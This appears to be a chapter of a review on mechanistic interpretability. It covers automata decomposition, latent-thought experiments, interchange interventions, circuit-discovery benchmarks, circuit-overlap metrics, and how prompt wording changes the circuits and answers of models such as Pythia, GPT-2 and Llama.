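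Flip-flops and parity have complementary roles, since a parity update is always reversible but the memory's previous bit can't be recovered after "w 1". *Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata* (2011) explains that the flip-flop is the only irreversible component the theorem requires, while there are many reversible ones.

A counter with a switch shows how a chain works. The inputs are "on", "off", 0 and 1, and the task is to find whether the number of 1s that arrive while the switch is on is odd or even. A flip-flop stores the position of the switch, and a parity flag changes when the input is 1 and the flip-flop holds "on". For "on 1 1 off 1 on 1", the flag changes three times, so the answer is odd.

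Parity flags and flip-flops can't produce every automaton. For example, no chain of them can count modulo 3. Under a constant input, a flip-flop doesn't lengthen the repeating pattern it receives from earlier components, and a parity flag can at most double that pattern's length. The length of every cycle is therefore a power of two, but a counter modulo 3 returns to its starting state every three steps.

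Tracking the order of five objects requires another kind of component. Besides parity, it involves the 60 even permutations of five objects, which form a simple group. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) uses the theorem to construct shallow transformers for many automata, but only those whose groups are "solvable", meaning that they break down into counters modulo prime numbers. The construction doesn't cover this task because the group of even permutations of five objects isn't solvable.

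The number of components can also be very large. The version of the theorem in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) allows up to 2ⁿ components for an automaton with n states, which is more than a million for 20 states. The theorem guarantees that a chain exists, but not that a model of reasonable size can contain it or that training will produce it. Zhou's models learned the ordinary flip-flop but failed when they had to keep several past values in order.

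The theorem is a good reason to include both an irreversible and a reversible task in a set of tests, but it is not evidence that a trained model divides its work the same way. Some of the permutation models that Li and colleagues studied computed parity first and the rest afterwards, while others solved the same problem without that division.

It also applies only once someone has specified the states and the effect of each input, which ordinary prose often leaves unstated.

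## Telling a mechanism from a readable pattern

A model can solve even a completely specified task in more than one way. The formula "(A and B) or C" gives the same result as "(A or C) and (B or C)" for all eight combinations of true and false. A model could compute "A and B" and combine the result with C, or it could compute "A or C" and "B or C" and combine those. Either way it would get every question right, so we can't tell which method it uses from its answers, however many questions we ask. We may not be able to tell by looking inside the model with a probe either, because a probe can find a quantity that plays no part in the answer.

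### A quotient that the model holds but does not pass on

Darade and Thorat studied transformers that output the digit at position D of a number N in base B. The prompt gives N, then B, then D, so the activations at D's position can hold information about all three. Probes did best at that position, explaining nearly all of the variation in B^D and 96% of the variation in the quotient N / B^D. This suggests that the model computes the quotient there and passes it to the positions where it writes the answer, which would then only have to drop the fraction and take the remainder after dividing by B.

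The probe scores are only partly due to training, because probes also recovered much of the quotient from untrained networks with random weights. At D's position, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one.

Darade and Thorat tested what the answer positions take from D's position by substituting what those positions would have taken from it in another prompt, the donor. Each donor differed from the original prompt in only one of the three numbers. Suppose the original has N = 200, B = 6 and D = 1. Then 200 divided by 6, rounded down, is 33, and 33 modulo 6 is 3. The table compares two predictions for this example with the results across all their test prompts.

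| Donor's change | Answer if D's position passes on the quotient | Answer if it passes on only D | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 300 | 2 | 3 | original answer, 100% |
| B = 7 | 4 | 3 | original answer, 100% |
| D = 2 | 5 | 5 | donor's answer, 99.84% |

Only a change in D carried over. The donor with a different base also counts against B^D, which would have changed from 6 to 7.

Blocking the connection at different depths gave a similar result. Accuracy stayed at 99.75% when the answer positions could not attend to D's position in layers 4 to 9, but fell to 35.06% when the block covered layers 1 to 9. The model evidently gets most of what it needs from D's position early on. A search for the connections that matter then showed that N, B and D reach the answer positions by mostly separate routes. With about a fifth of the candidate connections kept, accuracy was 93.40%, and 17 of the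 18 routes were the same in all three trained models.

The model could still compute the quotient at the answer positions, once the three numbers have arrived there. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens at those positions. Their experiments rule out one natural place for the calculation, which is a narrower result than the title *Represented Is Not Computed* suggests.

### Latent thoughts and a control without recurrence

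Latent reasoning models carry out intermediate steps without writing words. After reading the prompt, the model feeds its hidden state back in as the next input, repeats this several times, and then answers. These states are called latent thoughts. Researchers have reported readable patterns in the latent thoughts of models trained with two well-known methods, Coconut and CODI. On graph problems, Coconut's early thoughts give some probability to several possible next nodes, and later ones concentrate on nodes that lead to the target. This looks like breadth-first search, which explores all the nearby nodes before moving further out. On arithmetic problems, CODI's thoughts often decode to correct intermediate results, as if the model were using a scratchpad.

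*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested these interpretations with a control model that went through the same training stages as Coconut but had fixed, learned tokens in place of the fed-back states. The control still showed the pattern, which it should not have done if feeding states back produces the search. Another version of Coconut kept the feedback but sometimes trained on stages out of order, and its pattern was reversed, with the probability on candidate nodes starting high and falling. On arithmetic, the control's thoughts decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's.

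The control does not rule out search, because the fixed tokens give the model extra positions to compute in, and it could be searching in its ordinary layers. But if a model without recurrence shows the same pattern, the pattern can't be evidence that recurrence carries out the search.

Aswal and colleagues also removed the thoughts at test time. All the models in this table started from GPT-2 small.

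| Model | Graph problems | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control without recurrence | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages out of order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut solves the graph problems just as well without the thoughts that seem to contain its search. On arithmetic, the same method produces a model that depends heavily on its thoughts. In the version with its stages out of order, removing the thoughts improved arithmetic, but copying all of them from one problem into a run on another moved the output strongly towards the first problem's answer. The thoughts therefore affected this model's answers, and on balance made them worse. A removal experiment alone would have shown only that the model could do arithmetic without them.

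Liang and Pan examined CODI on their chain of numbers, where each state is the previous state times the next input, plus 1, modulo 50. Their small CODI model had six latent steps, and on chains of three inputs the middle state was readable at all six. They then changed the second input and tried to restore the original answer by patching. This worked every time at the marker before the first latent step, about 80% of the time at step 1, about 70% at step 2, and never from step 3 onwards.

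Liang and Pan also stopped the answer position from attending to any latent step or to the markers around them, and accuracy fell to 3.8%. Restoring access to any single step from 1 to 4 recovered most of the lost accuracy, so steps 3 and 4 do hold a usable copy of the state. Patching them probably failed because the other steps still held the wrong state. Only steps 5 and 6 held a readable state that the model showed little sign of using.

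The step-by-step computation also depended on problem length. The model formed every intermediate state in problems with two or three updates, but only the last one or two states were readable in problems with four or more, including those with 31.

The results also depended on the modulus. Modulo 50, multiplying by 25 gives 0 if the previous state was even and 25 if it was odd, so one update can erase nearly everything that came before. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 erase some information. A model can therefore do fairly well from a rough summary of the early inputs and the last few updates. Modulo a prime such as 41, no input erases information. Accuracy dropped sharply with prime moduli, and on long problems even the last intermediate state was no longer readable.

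Liang and Pan found the same contrast when they replaced the arithmetic with random lookup tables and varied how many of the tables were reversible. So a generator's settings can determine which mechanism a researcher finds. Parity resembles the prime case because its update is always reversible.

### An interchange intervention on a formula

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a stated algorithm to compare against. It has four steps:

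1. Write down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, and choose an activation that might hold one of them.
2. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. In the algorithm, replace the variable's value on the base input with its value on the source input, and compute the answer.
3. Make the same replacement in the model, copying the chosen activation from the source run into the base run.
4. Check whether the two answers match, and repeat for many pairs.

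The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li and colleagues applied this to a GPT-2 model they had trained on the formula "(A and B) or C". Suppose A is false, B is true and C is false in the base input, so the answer is false. The table shows what the model should answer after a swap, depending on what the copied activation holds.

| Source: A, B, C | Source's own answer | Holds "A and B" | Holds "A or C" | Holds C | Holds the final answer |
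|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, false, false | false | false | true | false | false |
| false, false, true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true, true, false | true | true | true | false | true |

The first row separates the two forms of the formula. Both inputs have the answer false, but if the model uses the second form, swapping "A or C" should make it answer true. The last row separates C from the final answer. Most of the generated problems had "A and B" false, so C and the final answer were easy to confuse at position 77 of layer 7.

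Li and colleagues swapped activations between every pair of inputs in a sample, in both directions, to find out which inputs caused the failed swaps at that position. They linked two inputs if both swaps gave the predicted answer. Starting from a well-connected input, they kept adding whichever input left the group most densely linked, and stopped before the share of linked pairs fell below 98%. "A and B" was false for the inputs in the resulting group and true for the rest. A classifier given the truth values of A, B and C could predict which group a new input belonged to.

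Agreement was high within both groups, but this means little for the inputs left over. When "A and B" is true, the formula is true whatever C is, so every swap between two such inputs should leave the answer at true, and a patch that did nothing would also give the expected answer.

The same weakness affects Li and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1 8B, which looked for a part of the activation that holds the language spoken in a city. Swapping that part between cities gave the predicted answer only 14.3% of the time overall. The rate was about 98% within a group of mainly English-speaking cities and within another of mainly Spanish-speaking ones, but swapping the language between two English-speaking cities isn't supposed to change the answer.

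In a third, more informative test, Gemma-2 2B read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to say who filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the name using the position of the right sentence in the list. Swaps gave the predicted answer in both directions for only 24% of input pairs. The successful inputs mainly asked about the first three sentences or the last one, and among these, 90% of swaps gave the predicted answer. Many of those swaps should change the answer, so a patch that did nothing would fail. The position hypothesis seems to hold near the ends of the list but not in the middle, which an overall average would have hidden.

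For the formula, Li and colleagues repeated the sorting on "A and B". Besides the near-perfect match at position 81, they had found a weaker one at position 78 of layer 5, which reflected A alone. They conclude that the model computes "A and B" first and then combines it with C. This is the best-supported reading, but they mapped the activations only for the variables in that form of the formula, so they would have missed a second route through "A or C" and "B or C".

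### Testing the methods on circuits that are already known

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is said to carry out a task. Researchers usually can't check whether a method has found the right circuit, because nobody knows which circuit is right. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *InterpBench* by training 86 small transformers to contain circuits they had chosen in advance.

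Most of the circuits came from short programs. An existing tool, Tracr, can translate such a program into transformer weights, but most of the weights are zero, which makes the result a poor stand-in for a trained model. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new models to give correct answers and meet two other goals. Swapping a component assigned to a program variable should change the output as swapping that variable would in the program, and swapping any other component should leave the output unchanged.

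They added the last goal to an earlier method. To see why they needed it, suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and one component does the whole calculation, while two others add x and subtract x. Those two cancel out in normal runs and when an experimenter swaps only the main component. But swapping just one of those two would change the output, so they are not really outside the circuit.

On 16 of these models, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison, using circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown which method was better. But training had left the models with unusually small gradients, which may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Another limitation is that some components outside the "known" circuits affected the output when Gupta and colleagues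 set components to zero instead of swapping their values.

The benchmark *MIB* compares methods on four pretrained models and one model trained to contain a known circuit. Its four main tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. It measures the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

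f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component patched. This works like the recovery formula, with the circuit in place of the patched run. A large circuit can score well just by including most of the network, so *MIB* measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It then computes the average distance from 1, so 0 is the best score. These were the results for Llama-3.1 8B in 2025:

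| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Colours | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Whole components, with integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

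Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. The version with integrated gradients, which averages several such estimates, did best overall. Information flow routes, which involve no intervention, sometimes did worse than a random circuit. These scores are from 2025, and newer methods on *MIB*'s public leaderboards may have scored higher since.

A circuit can reproduce a model's behavior without matching the mechanism the model uses. Patching every connection, rather than estimating the effect of doing so, gave the best score for GPT-2 on the name task (0.02). But on a model with a known circuit for a version of the same task, this method's ranking of the connections scored only 0.28, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the best method scored 0.81. *MIB* suggests that exact patching may have done poorly because it is slow, so the researchers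 ran it on fewer examples, or because it tests connections one at a time and can miss how they work together.

A separate part of *MIB* uses interchange interventions to look for single variables. For addition, the variable is the carry from the ones column, which is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should therefore change the answer from 42 to 32. Llama-3.1 8B gets 96% of additions right, but even at the best layer, the intervention gave the predicted answer only 65% of the time. For Gemma-2 2B, the results were no better than chance. The models may not use a carry, or they may store it in a form that these methods can't isolate.

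Results were better for the position of the correct option in the easy science questions. The benchmark's strongest method overall was distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation and swaps only some of the rotated coordinates. It reached 84% at Llama's best layer. Selecting among the original coordinates reached 82%, swapping the whole activation 72%, and selecting features from a sparse autoencoder 67%. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it trains on the proposed algorithm's predictions, so its results need checking on pairs it has not seen.

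### Which evidence supports which claim

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels, following Judea Pearl. An associational claim is that two things occur together. An interventional claim is that changing one thing changes the other, on average over a set of prompts. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, such as that the model's answer to a particular prompt would have been different if a particular activation had been different. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher level.

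The table applies this to generated tasks.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on new problems | The model can do the task on problems of this kind | Which algorithm it uses |
| A probe can read a quantity | The activations contain the information | Whether the model uses it |
| A matched control lacks the pattern | The pattern depends on what the control lacks | Whether the pattern affects the answer |
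| Patching a state changes the answer as predicted | The state can steer the answer on the tested prompts | Whether the model needs it, and whether other routes exist |
| Removing a state ruins the answer | The model relies on it when the rest is intact | What the state represents |
| Swaps match the algorithm for every variable and nearly all input pairs | The algorithm describes the model on this set of inputs | Whether it still does at other lengths or in other wordings |

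Even the last row does not show that the algorithm is the only correct description, because a different algorithm could predict the same result for every swap tested. The patching patterns in the permutation experiments had the same limitation.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without additional assumptions, which seems too pessimistic for a single prompt. A researcher can run the same prompt through the same network with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The result still depends on what replaces the activation and what stays fixed, so the claim has to specify both. For example, "the model needed this state" is too vague to test, but it could be restated as the testable claim that replacing this state with the one from another prompt changes the answer.

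They also compared wording with evidence in 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed, for instance when a paper patched one set of components and called it "the circuit" rather than "a circuit". The figure depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", which some researchers use to mean only that a probe can recover the information, so it is better evidence of ambiguous language than of wrong findings.

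## How a change of wording changes answers and circuits

An algorithm can predict the result of every swap on one template and still fail when the same problem is worded differently. Generated tasks rarely test this because their wording hardly varies. Even the coin-flip version of parity uses one sentence per bit, in a fixed order.

Texts that pose the same problem can differ in at least six ways. The table shows each way on one branching problem. The answer is 7 in every version, and would be 4 if the actual light were green instead of red.

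| What changes | The problem |
|---|---|
| Nothing | If the light is red, take box 7. Otherwise take box 4. The light is red. |
| Words | If the lamp is red, grab crate 7. Otherwise grab crate 4. The lamp is red. |
| Syntax | A red light means that you take box 7, and any other light means that you take box 4. The light is red. |
| Length | If it is the case that the light is red, then you should take box 7. Otherwise you should take box 4. The light is red. |
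| Order | The light is red. If the light is red, take box 7. Otherwise take box 4. |
| Irrelevant detail | If the light is red, take box 7. Otherwise take box 4. The light is red, and box 4 is heavy. |
| Unstated premises | If drivers have to stop, take box 7. Otherwise take box 4. The traffic light is red. |

It is hard to make only one of these changes at a time. Irrelevant detail makes a prompt longer, and a new sentence structure often changes the order. The changes also differ in what a model has to do. Once it has processed synonyms, it can continue exactly as before, but if the rule mentions stopping, the model first has to supply the fact that drivers stop at a red light. Sen Sharma and colleagues found with lists that a change of order can change the computation without changing the answer.

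### Deleting one token from a question

In 2023, Jin and colleagues released CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A question describes which variables affect which, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether an action makes an outcome more likely. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues used it to generate 9,866 new questions of ten types, then deleted parts of the text to see what the models' answers depended on.

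Their most fine-grained test used "marginal" questions, in which the model has to combine several probabilities into an overall one. If an outcome has a probability of 80% in half of a population and 30% in the other half, its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. They ran each question 100 times on GPT-5.2, then deleted each token in turn and ran each shortened version another 100 times.

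GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made it almost always fail. It answered a nearly identical question with different variable names correctly in only 8% of runs. Deleting any one of many tokens from this second question raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. None of these deletions would matter to a person working out the answer.

The scores probably exaggerate the change inside the model. If a model answers with little randomness, a slight shift in its preference between "yes" and "no" can move the score from 100% to 0%. Counting changed answers in patching has the same drawback. The test also seems to have used GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning. In that mode, the model got 74.9% of marginal questions right, compared with 99.1% at a medium reasoning setting, where few near-identical questions could score as low as 8%.

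Deleting much more of the text often made less difference. Five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points when Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions, the description of the causal structure, or both, although a formal solution requires both. Removing some or all of the probabilities makes the answer impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

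The generator's regular wording helps explain these scores. Many questions about the effect of an action can be answered just by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the text says "increase" or "decrease". Questions about "collider bias" are even easier, because the answer is always no if the question asks whether one variable affects another, and always yes if it asks whether the variable does not. A random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, scored 87% using such surface features.

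Clarke and colleagues think the language models most likely learned such patterns from published CLADDER questions. Their results show that a high score on CLADDER is poor evidence of causal reasoning, but it is less clear whether the models rely on memorised patterns. A competent reasoner would also compare the two probabilities if nothing suggested a hidden common cause, and patterns learned in training don't easily explain why extra reasoning helps so much. On the other hand, whatever GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do on CLADDER does not carry over to CounterBench, a similar benchmark with abstract variable names, where they scored only 50% to 52% even with reasoning.

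Average accuracy can stay the same when a change of wording makes some answers right and others wrong. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on four published sets of CLADDER questions, one of which replaces ordinary nouns with nonsense words. These similar scores don't show that individual answers were unaffected by wording. A filter for correct answers would keep the question about "hard-working" and discard the nearly identical one.

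### Measuring the overlap between circuits

A model that gives the right answer in two wordings may still compute it in two ways. To find out, researchers often search for a circuit in each wording and compare the connections, or edges, that the two circuits contain. The usual measure is the Jaccard index:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them.

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 50, the index is 50/150, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit's edges are also in the other. The index also depends on the circuits' sizes. If a circuit with 400 edges lies entirely inside one with 800, the index is only 0.5. Some overlap also occurs by chance. If each circuit were a random selection of a fraction p of the model's edges, the expected index would be about p / (2 − p), which is 0.03 for circuits containing 5% of the edges and 0.18 for those containing 30%.

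Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how the index can mislead. They compared two versions of a transformer that predicts steps in formal proofs, an ordinary version and one with 75% of its weights held at zero. They ranked the attention heads in each circuit by their number of selected connections and compared the top ten. The index was 0.666, which looks like strong agreement. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by list order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When they broke the ties at random, the index for the same circuits fell to 0.028.

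Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an index of 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from a random baseline. Even two extractions from the same model, with an index of about 0.8, were only slightly more alike than random selections of the same size. Sheng and Fu compared models, but comparing wordings involves the same choices. They recommend reporting the extraction rule, threshold, handling of ties and a random baseline along with any overlap. Repeating the extraction on new examples in the same wording is just as useful, because it shows how much the circuits vary when the wording stays the same.

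### Templates with almost no edges in common

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a much larger effect of wording. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement, the choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They used a refinement of edge attribution patching to extract a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in different templates. The circuits were large enough to come within 20% of the full model's behaviour on average.

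In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Noise in circuit extraction can't explain this, because it would reduce the overlap within groups too. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit for a whole task, since a language allows endless templates. An intervention that works on the templates a researcher has studied could then fail on a new one.

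The prompts "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" illustrate the danger. The index for their circuits was only 0.126. One test ran the second prompt with only the first prompt's circuit active and everything else fixed at its values from a corrupted prompt. The model's preference for the correct verb form, measured as a difference in probability, fell from 0.120 to −0.224. Using the second prompt's circuit on the first prompt reduced the preference less, from 0.353 to 0.257.

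Wu and colleagues interpret the negative score as a circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction, but a simpler explanation is that the circuit carried no useful information. The corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", calls for the other verb form, so its own score should also be negative, and an uninformative circuit would leave the model with that preference. The test is good evidence that the circuit did not transfer, but not that it reversed the effect.

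The two prompts also require different things of the model. To continue the sentence about the senators, the model has to carry the number of "senators" past several other words. In the other prompt, the next verb agrees with "parent", the last word, so its number is already at the position where the model makes its prediction. The templates differ in the same way, since "The [noun] from the [noun]" requires a link to an earlier noun and "The [noun] said the [noun]" does not. This difference could explain at least part of the division into two groups.

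If so, the circuits do reflect different computations, but the grammar of the sentences requires them. Wu and colleagues instead suspect that the circuits are redundant. They reason that a person could handle all the templates with one algorithm, so a model should need only one circuit, and that separate circuits are a sign of poor compression. For a person, "find the subject and match the verb to it" is one algorithm, but a transformer may still need different parts to carry it out depending on whether the subject is far away or is the last word.

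They also wrote 16 templates based on Python if-statements. Each prompt contains a condition and some code to run, then ends in "else" or "elif". After "else" the model should predict a colon and a new line, but after "elif" it should predict something different, because another condition must come next. The code before the keyword varies. In one template it checks a random number, and in another it changes a cell on a board. Like the prediction of "break", this task tests Python syntax, not the execution of a branch.

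Wu and colleagues used this task to test a possible remedy, which is to hold most of a model's weights at zero during training. Earlier work had found that this gives transformers smaller circuits, and such sparse models might save space by merging their circuits for different templates. The team compared a sparse model, with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million, with an ordinary model that performed about equally well. The average overlap between templates was 0.392 in the sparse model and 0.393 in the ordinary one. On a task about closing quotation marks, the sparse model's overlap was lower, at 0.312 compared with 0.369. Even sparser models had more overlap between templates, but their circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, perhaps because a model with very few weights has to reuse them for everything.

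An index of 0.39 still suggests that the circuits are related, however. Two circuits of equal size with that index share 56% of their edges, while random circuits would score about 0.03, since these circuits contained about 5% of the edges. The last word almost determines the answer here, and it would be surprising if a model had 16 separate methods for following "else" with a colon. Some of the edges that differ may not matter.

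### Different circuits that do the same work

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether such differences matter. In their main task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. It should continue with the target. They kept this format and varied only how common the words were. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they drew three sets of prompts and extracted one circuit per set in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

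| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit's accuracy on its own band | On other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, most of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words is noise. Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlap by 0.366, which alone would suggest that the model processes rare and common words differently, but repeated extractions from the same band give circuits that overlap by only 0.385. The circuits also work almost as well on other bands as on their own. In the four larger models, copying the state at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another made the model give the first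 prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

The noise plausibly comes from the extraction method, which removes edges one by one when doing so hardly changes the output. If two routes can do the same work, the method can remove either one, and a small difference in the prompts may determine which. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore think of a circuit as one sample from a set of interchangeable circuits. Keeping only the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions preserved almost all of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models.

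One piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges they call specific to one band, and found that other bands gained 81% to 97% as much accuracy as that band did. But that band's own gain equals the whole gap between the common edges and its full circuit. The added edges therefore probably included many that several bands share, which would explain why the other bands improved too.

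The averages in the table also hide a difference in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits from the two bands of rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits from the two bands of more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The circuits for rare words were larger, so the circuits for common words may lack edges that rare words require. In all five models, the prediction also settled later for rare words, after 78% to 90% of the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. A patch at one fixed layer could therefore work for one set of prompts and fail for the other, even if the mechanism is the same.

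In a short experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues varied prompt length by removing the ten words between the target and the repetition, and extracted new circuits from Pythia-160M. The circuit for the short prompts scored 82.7% on those prompts and 80.4% on the long ones. The circuit for the long prompts scored 92.4% on its own prompts and 88.9% on the short ones. The overlap between the two circuits was 0.539, a little lower than between the circuits for different frequency bands.

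To check that these tests can show when circuits are not interchangeable, the researchers built a branching task with two known computations. A cue at the start of the prompt tells the model either to copy a token from the prompt or to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLPs did the reverse, so the two rules depended on different parts of the model.

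In these six models, circuits extracted for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, while circuits extracted for different rules overlapped by 0.211. A circuit scored 99.9% on its own rule and 57.7% on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least in a small model where they are very different. Two mechanisms that shared most of their parts would be harder to distinguish.

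Bayat Makou and colleagues only partly answer Wu and colleagues, because the two groups varied different things. Bayat Makou's group also studied subject-verb agreement, and there too circuits lost at most 1.9 percentage points on words from another band. But every prompt had the same structure, with a second noun between the subject and the verb, so they did not test the effect of changing the structure.

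### One circuit in several kinds of sentence

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, changed the sentence structure. They searched for an agreement circuit in Pythia-1B using only openings such as "The key to the cabinet". In the small circuit they found, ten neurons at the subject respond to its number, one attention head in layer 13 carries that information to the last position, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb.

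They then tested the same circuit on other sentences. They measured sufficiency as the recovery when the circuit's activations come from the partner prompt, and necessity as how much of the model's preference disappears when average values replace those activations.

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, as in "The key to the cabinet" | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause, as in "The key that opens the cabinet" | 86% | 89% |
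| Object relative clause, as in "The key that the guard lost" | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit works about as well on natural sentences as on the template it came from, though the 80 natural examples are still matched pairs, because Yao and colleagues wrote the partner sentences by hand. Activations from one template could also control the verb in another. But the circuit failed when the researchers added an adverb to the templates, and activations from sentences with nothing between subject and verb worked poorly in the others. Necessity and sufficiency were also lowest for those sentences. In them, as in some of the GPT-2 small templates, the subject is the last word, so the model doesn't have to move its number to a later position.

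These results show that a circuit found on one template can control a model's behaviour on several others, but not that it is the only such circuit or that separate searches on each template would find the same parts. Yao and colleagues say that another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number information. They also chose the circuit partly by hand, starting from 21 candidate neurons and removing three that made little difference. Their findings are therefore compatible with low overlap between circuits extracted from different templates.

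### Moving a judgement between answer formats

The instructions and answer format can vary, as well as the problem. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studies models that grade texts. Gemma-3 12B, for example, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

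Rewording the instructions had little effect on the circuits, which overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Only renaming the labels that mark the parts of the prompt reduced the overlap noticeably. This may be because the model uses these labels to find the texts it has to compare, while the exact wording of the request matters less. A generator that always used the same labels would not reveal this dependence.

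The researchers then extracted one circuit for ratings from 1 to 5 and another for answers such as "Yes" and "No", and treated the parts common to both as the model's judgement. To test this, they stored the activations of those parts during a prompt that deserved a high rating and copied them into a yes-or-no prompt whose answer should be negative. If the activations represent the judgement in a form that both formats can use, the answer should change to positive. The table gives the percentage of answers that became positive.

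| Model | Does one sentence follow from another? | Are two sentences similar? | Is a review positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.1% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.0% | 5.1% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.7% | 96.8% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4.2% | no figure | 0.0% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the judgement is stable but that the final stage, which turns it into a word, depends on the format. Qwen2.5 7B fits this description well. The transfer failed for most of the other combinations, which could mean either that the final stage cannot use a correct judgement or that the judgement itself differs between the two formats. There is some evidence for their reading, since shifting the activations along a single direction still moved the output in some cases where copying the whole pattern did not. This suggests that the formats share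 a component of the judgement, but not that they share the whole computation.

Measuring overlap alone would not have revealed these failures. The copied parts belong to both circuits by definition, yet exchanging their activations often failed. The same component can hold different information in different prompts, so two circuits with identical edges could still carry out different computations.

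### Two mechanisms, or one measured too finely

When vocabulary or length changes, the evidence favours a single mechanism with several interchangeable routes. Circuits found for different wordings differ about as much as circuits found for the same wording, and most of them work on each other's prompts. It is unclear whether a single mechanism also handles changes in syntax. The two groups of templates in GPT-2 small differ too much for the difference to be noise, but the circuit in Pythia-1B covers several sentence structures. The researchers studied different models and asked different questions about them.

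To decide between the two readings, a researcher could extract several circuits for each of Wu and colleagues' templates and run every circuit on every other template, with a control like the two-rule task. If circuits from the two groups failed on each other's templates while repeated extractions within a group succeeded, that would be good evidence of two mechanisms. The result for the senators and the parent suggests this, but it comes from one pair of prompts out of 1,000, and the transfer failed in only one direction.

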